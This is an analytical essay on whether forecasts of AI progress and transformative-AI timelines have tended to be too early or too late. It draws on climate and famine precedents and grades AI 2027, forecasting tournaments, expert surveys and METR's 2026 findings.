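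Freudenburg and Muselli argued that industry attacks on alarming findings could make the scientific consensus on climate too mild. Their argument applies less well to AI, because parts of the AI industry have a financial incentive to claim that progress will be fast. That incentive doesn't extend to claiming that AI is dangerous, though. David Sacks, for example, was a venture capitalist before he joined the White House and attacked the "Doomers".

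People can also benefit from raising alarm about AI. *the psychology of ai doom* argues that warning about AI makes people and companies seem more important, and that stricter laws create customers for firms that sell help with compliance. The writer says he has seen people start with mild warnings, get attention and praise, and become more alarmist. This is his own impression, but it describes a pressure toward predicting early dates that could affect non-profit researchers, who have no shares in AI companies.

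In the interviews, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies, which fits the financial incentives. But company researchers may know more about unreleased systems, and people who expect an explosion may be more likely to join those companies. Exxon's scientists projected about as much warming as academics did, despite their employer's interests, so a financial motive does not prove that AI forecasts are biased.

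### Yearly evidence

AI forecasters get feedback much faster than people who forecast sea level in 2100 or a nuclear war. They can compare each year's systems with what they expected and revise their dates. Bengio shortened his timeline within months of ChatGPT's release. Most of the 20 people Obsolete interviewed for its article in late 2025 said their timelines to dangerous systems had lengthened slightly over the previous year. People who revise in both directions are less likely to keep the same bias for decades.

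Frequent evidence won't correct a forecast if the forecaster explains it away. Ehrlich could see new harvest figures every year, and he attributed a good harvest largely to the weather. The evidence on AI is also indirect, because nobody knows how closely test results track what AI systems can do in real work, so a forecaster can be right about next year's scores and still be badly wrong about when AI will transform the economy.

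### The nearest thing to an IPCC assessment

The *International AI Safety Report* is the document on AI that most resembles an IPCC report. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 30 people, led by Bengio, wrote the 2026 edition, and over 100 experts contributed. An advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations reviewed a draft, as did companies and campaign groups.

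The writers had more freedom than IPCC writers do. Governments must approve the summary of an IPCC report line by line, while the advisory panel on AI gave only technical feedback. The contributors also held very different views. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI and warns of its dangers, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of AI hype.

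On the pace of progress, the writers said it was plausible that AI would slow down or plateau by 2030, continue at its current rate or "accelerate dramatically". They included four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), each with a historical comparison:

| Progress after 2025 | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Quick at tasks that take people hours, but unreliable | Airliner speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
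| Slows | Useful assistants on longer tasks | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Continues | Able to do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Computer chips, which improved steadily for five decades |
| Accelerates | As good as people or better at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

In two of these comparisons the trend slowed, and in the other two it continued or sped up. The OECD chose all four comparisons to illustrate the scenarios, so they can't show how often technological trends break.

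Bengio himself made a much more specific forecast in 2023, when he estimated that human-level AI would arrive between 2028 and 2043. The edition he chaired treats both a stall and AI that matches human thinking by 2030 as plausible, and gives no probability for either. According to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent his views. Nearly anything that happens by 2030 will fit one of its four scenarios, so they are harder to prove wrong than an individual forecast like his.

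The AI panel kept the most dramatic possibility in its range, unlike the IPCC, which left accelerating ice flow out of its 2007 range for sea-level rise. The panel's scenario for continued progress also matches the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. At 80 per cent success and a seven-month doubling time, that length reaches a month in 2030. There is therefore no obvious sign that the panel toned down its range. It may have handled disagreement by including everyone's view, without telling governments which outcome to expect.

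Slow publication could still make such an assessment too mild. The 2026 edition reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year before. A reader relying on the year-old figure would have underestimated the task length by at least a factor of three. In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the project's leaders announced shorter updates between editions for this reason.

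Another large group of experts has since written about rapid progress in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), but the group is not an independent panel. The 22 authors include scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, and at least six of them, including Bengio and Hinton, had also written or advised on the 2026 safety report.

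### How far two precedents should move an open mind

Suppose someone thinks published AI timelines are equally likely to be too short or too long, ignoring the possibility that they are unbiased. She then learns that Ehrlich overstated famine and that the IPCC understated ice loss. The invented probabilities below show how she could combine these two pieces of evidence.

| What she learns | Probability if AI timelines are too short | Probability if they are too long | Ratio |
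|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich overstated famine | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| The IPCC understated ice loss | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The two probabilities in each row are close together because one community's mistakes reveal little about another's. Ehrlich's ratio is further from 1 because AI timelines share more features with his forecasts. Starting from even odds and treating the precedents as independent, she multiplies the ratios:

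1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, which gives 1.2 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 55 per cent.

Given both precedents, she should now think it 55 per cent likely that AI timelines are too short. With Ehrlich alone, she would have reached 60 per cent. If she doubled the likelihood ratio she assigned to Ehrlich from 1.5 to 3, the two precedents together would take her only to 71 per cent.

If a critic chose Ehrlich's case because he was wrong, it provides almost no evidence about whether AI timelines are too short or too long. Suppose the critic could choose from 20 independent past scares, and each had a 60 per cent chance of being a false alarm if AI timelines are too short, but only 40 per cent if they are too long. The chance of at least one false alarm is above 99.99 per cent in both cases, so the critic would almost certainly have had an example either way.

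Direct evidence could move her much further. If the AI community's own record were four times as likely under short-leaning timelines as under long-leaning ones, her odds would rise from 1.2 to 4.8, a probability of 83 per cent. Without the two precedents, she would have moved from 50 to 80 per cent on the same record.

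## Which way have AI timeline forecasts erred so far?

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet score forecasts of when it will. But many forecasters also predicted test scores, company revenues and other results for 2025 and 2026, and most of those results are now in. Progress in 2025 was slower than in the AI safety community's best-known scenario. Other AI experts mostly underestimated progress, and so did *superforecasters*, people selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

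### *AI 2027* and what happened in 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described step by step how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. In the scenario, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company early in 2027. AI systems then speed up AI research so much that they reach *superintelligence*, ability far beyond any person's, by the end of the year.

The authors later explained that 2027 was only their most likely single year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later. The two can differ because someone who considers 2027 the most likely year may still put most of the probability on later years. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the group started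 writing. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Lifland's own later median as 2030 for a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply.

In early 2026 the group's non-profit graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast each quantity moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means exactly as fast and 0.5 means half as fast. The graders sorted 15 predictions into categories, worked out a pace for each category and then combined the categories. Depending on how they averaged, reality had moved at between 58 and 66 per cent of the predicted pace, which they summarised as roughly 65 per cent. These are some of the comparisons:

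| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

A pace of 65 per cent stretches the calendar. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and its final surge, from automated coding to superintelligence, runs from about 21 to 33 months later. Dividing by 0.65 gives

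21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months,

so the surge would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow down. Allowing for that, they put the surge between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By this measure, the scenario overstated the speed of AI progress, though not all its authors necessarily did. *AI 2027* has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress had held at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, that milestone would have come around March 2028, a year later than in the scenario. The private forecast of Lifland, one of its authors, would have been too late, since his median was about two years after that. This assumes that the last steps to a superhuman coder take longer by the same proportion as the first ones, and nobody knows whether they will.

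### How much the grade depends on the graders

If the graders had counted all 15 predictions equally, the average pace would have been 75 per cent and the median 84 per cent. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. The graders gave these seven less weight because they are most uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. This lowered their own grade, so they probably didn't choose the weights to flatter themselves, but it shows how much a reasonable choice of weights can change the result.

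The same measurement can count as a hit or a miss, depending on which version of a forecast it is compared with. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the coding tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. That length grew 1.04 times as fast as a path from the scenario's own model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error and showed a steeper path.

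The lowest marks were for *uplift*, or how much AI speeds up the work of AI companies' researchers. Nobody measures this well, so the graders compared their own original forecast with their later estimates, and a group with a different opinion of uplift would have given a different mark. *AI 2027* appeared before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project conceded that it had overestimated uplift in early 2025, and that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. The low mark therefore mostly reflects a wrong starting point.

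By August 2026 the group put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent, and Kokotajlo used 75 per cent as his working figure. Some of the improvement may come from changes to the list of predictions. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group had removed older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, and the SWE-bench forecast was one of the clearest misses of the first round. The group said its biggest error on the new list was predicting far more public attention to AI than a survey showed. The scenario also predicted that China would have merged its leading AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of that.

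The group also graded the scenario's qualitative predictions and found most of them on pace. Some were easy to get right. The graders admitted that the passage about companies training AI to follow a written list of rules was already true when *AI 2027* appeared. A reader commented that he would give only a B or B− to the claim that companies would "frequently" update their models, because the scenario gave no frequency.

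Forecasters who grade their own predictions have a reason to be generous. But Kokotajlo and his co-authors published numbers that could embarrass them, and they released all the grades. Paul Ehrlich never did anything comparable. A grade would be more trustworthy if it came from outsiders who chose the list of predictions and their weights before seeing the results.

### Older forecasts from the safety community

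Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* joked that he "got it all right" and then listed exceptions. The only one about AI's capabilities was his forecast that AI would beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. It did so in late 2022, about three years earlier. He also expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He overestimated one social effect, predicting a rise in AI-generated propaganda that mostly did not come.

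Scott Alexander, who wrote that review, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. The essay also doesn't show how the community's forecasters did on average, because many people speculated about AI in 2021 and few would still discuss this essay if it had been badly wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's early forecasts were much worse. In 2001 he expected his new institute to build an AI that would pass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. In 1999 he feared that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, could wipe out humanity within about a decade. Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, collected these and other examples in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that people concerned about AI deferred too much to Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger, given his mixed record.

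Yudkowsky and others replied that he wrote these things when he was about 20 and disowned them soon afterwards, and that Garfinkel's list left out his more accurate predictions. His youth is a good reason not to judge his present views by his old ones. But the dates he forecast have passed, so the forecasts still count as overstatements in any tally of the community's record. They can't count for much, since they came from one man when the community hardly existed.

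Yudkowsky did better on a later question. In late 2021 he gave at least a 16 per cent chance that by 2025 an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, who expected smoother progress, gave it about 8 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both men underestimated progress, since they had thought this outcome unlikely.

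Another influential forecast from the safety community also looks too slow. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power someone would need to train transformative AI and when they could afford it, and her median date was around 2050. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's later review of her work. He found that she had been close on the price of computing power and on companies' willingness to pay for it. But she had assumed that better algorithms would make training 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years these rates give

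1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7 and 3⁵ = 243,

so the forecast missed a 65-fold gain in efficiency. Her source had measured progress on an easy task, where researchers had already found most of the improvements. Alexander adds that her smaller errors all pointed the same way. Cotra had warned that this was the number she was least sure of.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies how to improve forecasts, held a contest on long-term dangers between June and October 2022. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, including superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The contest rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, because the organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could change one another's minds.

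Participants answered 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 were known. These 38 questions covered subjects from renewable energy and nuclear weapons to AI test scores, and the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the full set.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9 per cent. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast of 16 per cent over the superforecasters' by 8 to 1, even though they forecast several months later and so had more evidence. However, this is only one question, and an unusually striking one. The forecasting contest also ended just before the release of ChatGPT, which was followed by many people revising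 their views of AI.

FRI found no clear link between how worried participants were about long-term risk and how accurate their short-term forecasts were, so short-term accuracy gives little reason to trust one side's view of that risk over the other's.

### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

FRI now also runs a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, its members are AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 with results up to October.

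| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd, well above the panel's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes 3-hour coding tasks 80% of the time | Most of the panel | Reached in April 2026 |
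| $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. He thought the leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. Some leaders were further off. Elon Musk, for example, said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, a prediction that *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false.

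Scoring a forecast before its deadline can bias the result, and here the bias favours Todd's conclusion. Because the best score on a test can only rise, a forecast of 32 per cent for December could be proved too low by October, but no forecast could be proved too high until December. An early count of missed dates for a disaster has the opposite bias, toward finding that forecasters overstated the risk. Todd expected frontier AI companies to have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, and he thinks this may prove too high.

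The bias can't explain a gap as large as the one on FrontierMath, where AI scored almost three times what Todd, one of the more optimistic panellists, expected. Todd belongs to the community that his results vindicate, and he chose which questions to discuss. But he published his own misses, the worst of which was on mathematics. He had given a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for such a solution was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026, although checking it could take years.

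Todd gave two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he wrongly expected it to fall halfway back to its old rate. He had also misread the scores. A test score that grows exponentially takes as long to rise from 2 to 4 per cent as from 10 to 20 per cent, so someone who sees a gain of two points in one year and expects two more the next will predict far too little progress. The people who trusted the steep trend in AI did best, whereas Maslowski's team went wrong on Arctic ice by extending a steep trend too far.

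Some predictions are hard to score. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's January 2026 prediction that AI would be unable to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of AI proofs that summer, he assumed he had been wrong, but then found the case more ambiguous. His forecast for the length of coding tasks, by contrast, was clearly too low within two months.

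### Test scores and real-world effects

AI can do well on tests without having much effect on the world. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. If he is right, we would expect forecasters to have underestimated test scores and overestimated real-world effects.

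A survey by the AI Digest, an educational website, lets us compare the two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how the survey's 421 respondents did on questions about the end of 2025. Most came from the AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X. Half of the respondents expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of this ending extremely badly above 10 per cent. Their views were therefore close to those of the AI safety community.

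| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research tasks in machine learning (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
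| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Of the median forecasts for the tests, two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high, so the errors had no clear direction. The error on revenue went against Patel's suggestion, because the companies earned nearly twice as much as the median forecast. Part of that gap arose because the survey gave people an old starting figure for revenue, but even someone who had the correct figure and expected revenue to triple would have forecast only about $19 billion. The error on public concern about AI did fit his suggestion, because concern grew far less than the forecasters expected.

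The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. It raised all three that it kept: for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and for the ability of models to act on their own. The median forecasts for these were 60, 30 and 65 per cent. Their average Brier score is

(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26,

slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50 per cent every time. The forecasters most underestimated how much AI could help people without expertise to make a biological weapon. Three related questions, all decided by one company, are a small test, but if anything they point to understatement of danger.

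People who expected human-level machines by 2030 had forecast higher test scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This fits FRI's finding that worried people were neither better nor worse at short-term forecasts. The survey's sample was self-selected, so we can't infer from it how typical AI researchers or economists would have done.

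Other evidence on real-world effects is mixed. Members of FRI's panel mostly expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7 per cent. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Propaganda, public attention and government action in China all developed more slowly than in Kokotajlo's scenarios. Forecasters may have expected too little from customers, who can start paying for AI within weeks, and too much from voters and governments, but this is a guess based on only a handful of cases.

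The technology writer Ramez Naam has made the strongest claim that forecasters overstate what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he used figures that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in autumn 2026 about how their own researchers use AI. In that work, AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google DeepMind and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The graph published with *AI 2027* had projected that by the end of 2026 AI would be completing tasks that take months. Naam puts the gap at more than a hundredfold and says it is growing.

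Naam applies the forecast to real work, but the graph showed task lengths on METR's scale, which uses tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and it came with a warning that real work might go differently. METR's times also come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Naam replies that a tenfold difference still leaves most of the gap unexplained. He is right that anyone who read the graph as a forecast of AI's practical ability would have been badly misled. But his 16-minute figure includes his own adjustments for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and it depends on which tasks researchers chose to hand over.

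### Why a new date is not an error

A change in a forecast does not show which way the old one erred. AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI experts, asked thousands of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives a 50 per cent chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than the date in the project's 2022 survey. If such machines arrive in 2075, both dates will have been too early, and the revision will have made the forecast worse.

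AI timeline forecasts cannot be scored until events settle them. Until then, a revision shows only how forecasters reacted to news. A long run of revisions in one direction is still a warning sign, because someone who weighs evidence well should be surprised in both directions about equally often. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* says that expert medians have moved from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. The 2033 figure comes from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, where the combined forecast of about 2,000 people in February 2026 gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2033. The 2060 figure comes from AI Impacts, which surveyed published researchers and asked about something more demanding, so some of the 27-year shift reflects differences in who was asked and what they were asked.

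Forecasts can depend on definitions even within one survey. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The 50 per cent date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task, although the two questions sound almost the same.

A forecast date can also move later even if the forecaster made no mistake and hasn't changed her mind. Suppose she thinks that transformative AI, if it hasn't already arrived, has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any given year. Her median is about 6.6 years away, because 0.9^6.6 ≈ 0.5. If it hasn't arrived a year later, her median is still 6.6 years away, so the date is a year later. Peter Wadhams's dates for an ice-free Arctic also moved later, but he had said each time that the ice would almost certainly be gone, so each missed date counted against him.

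Kokotajlo and Lifland publish revised forecasts every few months, and their dates have moved both later and earlier. Their timelines got longer over 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues reported Kokotajlo's median as November 2027 and Lifland's as January 2030. Lifland put a 10 per cent chance on arrival before June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance on arrival after October 2070. Almost any outcome would fit a range that wide, so we will learn little about the quality of his forecast from a single arrival date.

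In the same update, the group changed what its dates mean. They now apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The group's earlier supporting documents had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, although some members had assumed there would be none. The change turns the dated forecasts into projections. If governments or companies deliberately slow AI down, anyone scoring the dates will first have to work out how fast it would otherwise have developed.

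### The jump in November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published a report on AI research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Four METR staff had spent 11 weeks there, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

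Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August they had thought that events were running behind the scenario. All the authors now expect that an AI better than the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and they see a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work by the end of that year. Those forecasts can't be scored yet. But in their August model, the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026 was under 4 per cent, even with the settings of Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress. If METR's estimate is right, the best-known forecasters with short timelines had underestimated this speed-up.

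Other safety researchers had also expected little acceleration. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not foreseen the acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how to control AI systems, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Safety researchers have also expected slower progress than some AI companies. Anthropic predicted very powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6 per cent.

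Outsiders can't check the report properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying the details could help its competitors. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely accepted METR's findings but came to doubt that AI explained most of the acceleration. When researchers work faster, a sensible company gives them more computing power for experiments, and METR had not ruled out that this extra computing power caused much of the acceleration.

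Tadepalli also distrusts what employees say about their own speed. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. He calculated that even a sevenfold gain would mean the company should prefer firing 98 per cent of its researchers to giving up its best AI. When OpenAI gave its own researchers a similar choice, they typically said they would give up 40 per cent of their colleagues to keep the latest AI instead of an older model. He calculated that this implies they work only about 1.3 times faster. If Anthropic's researchers have gained no more than that, an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times is probably too high, and the August model was not as far off as its developers now believe.
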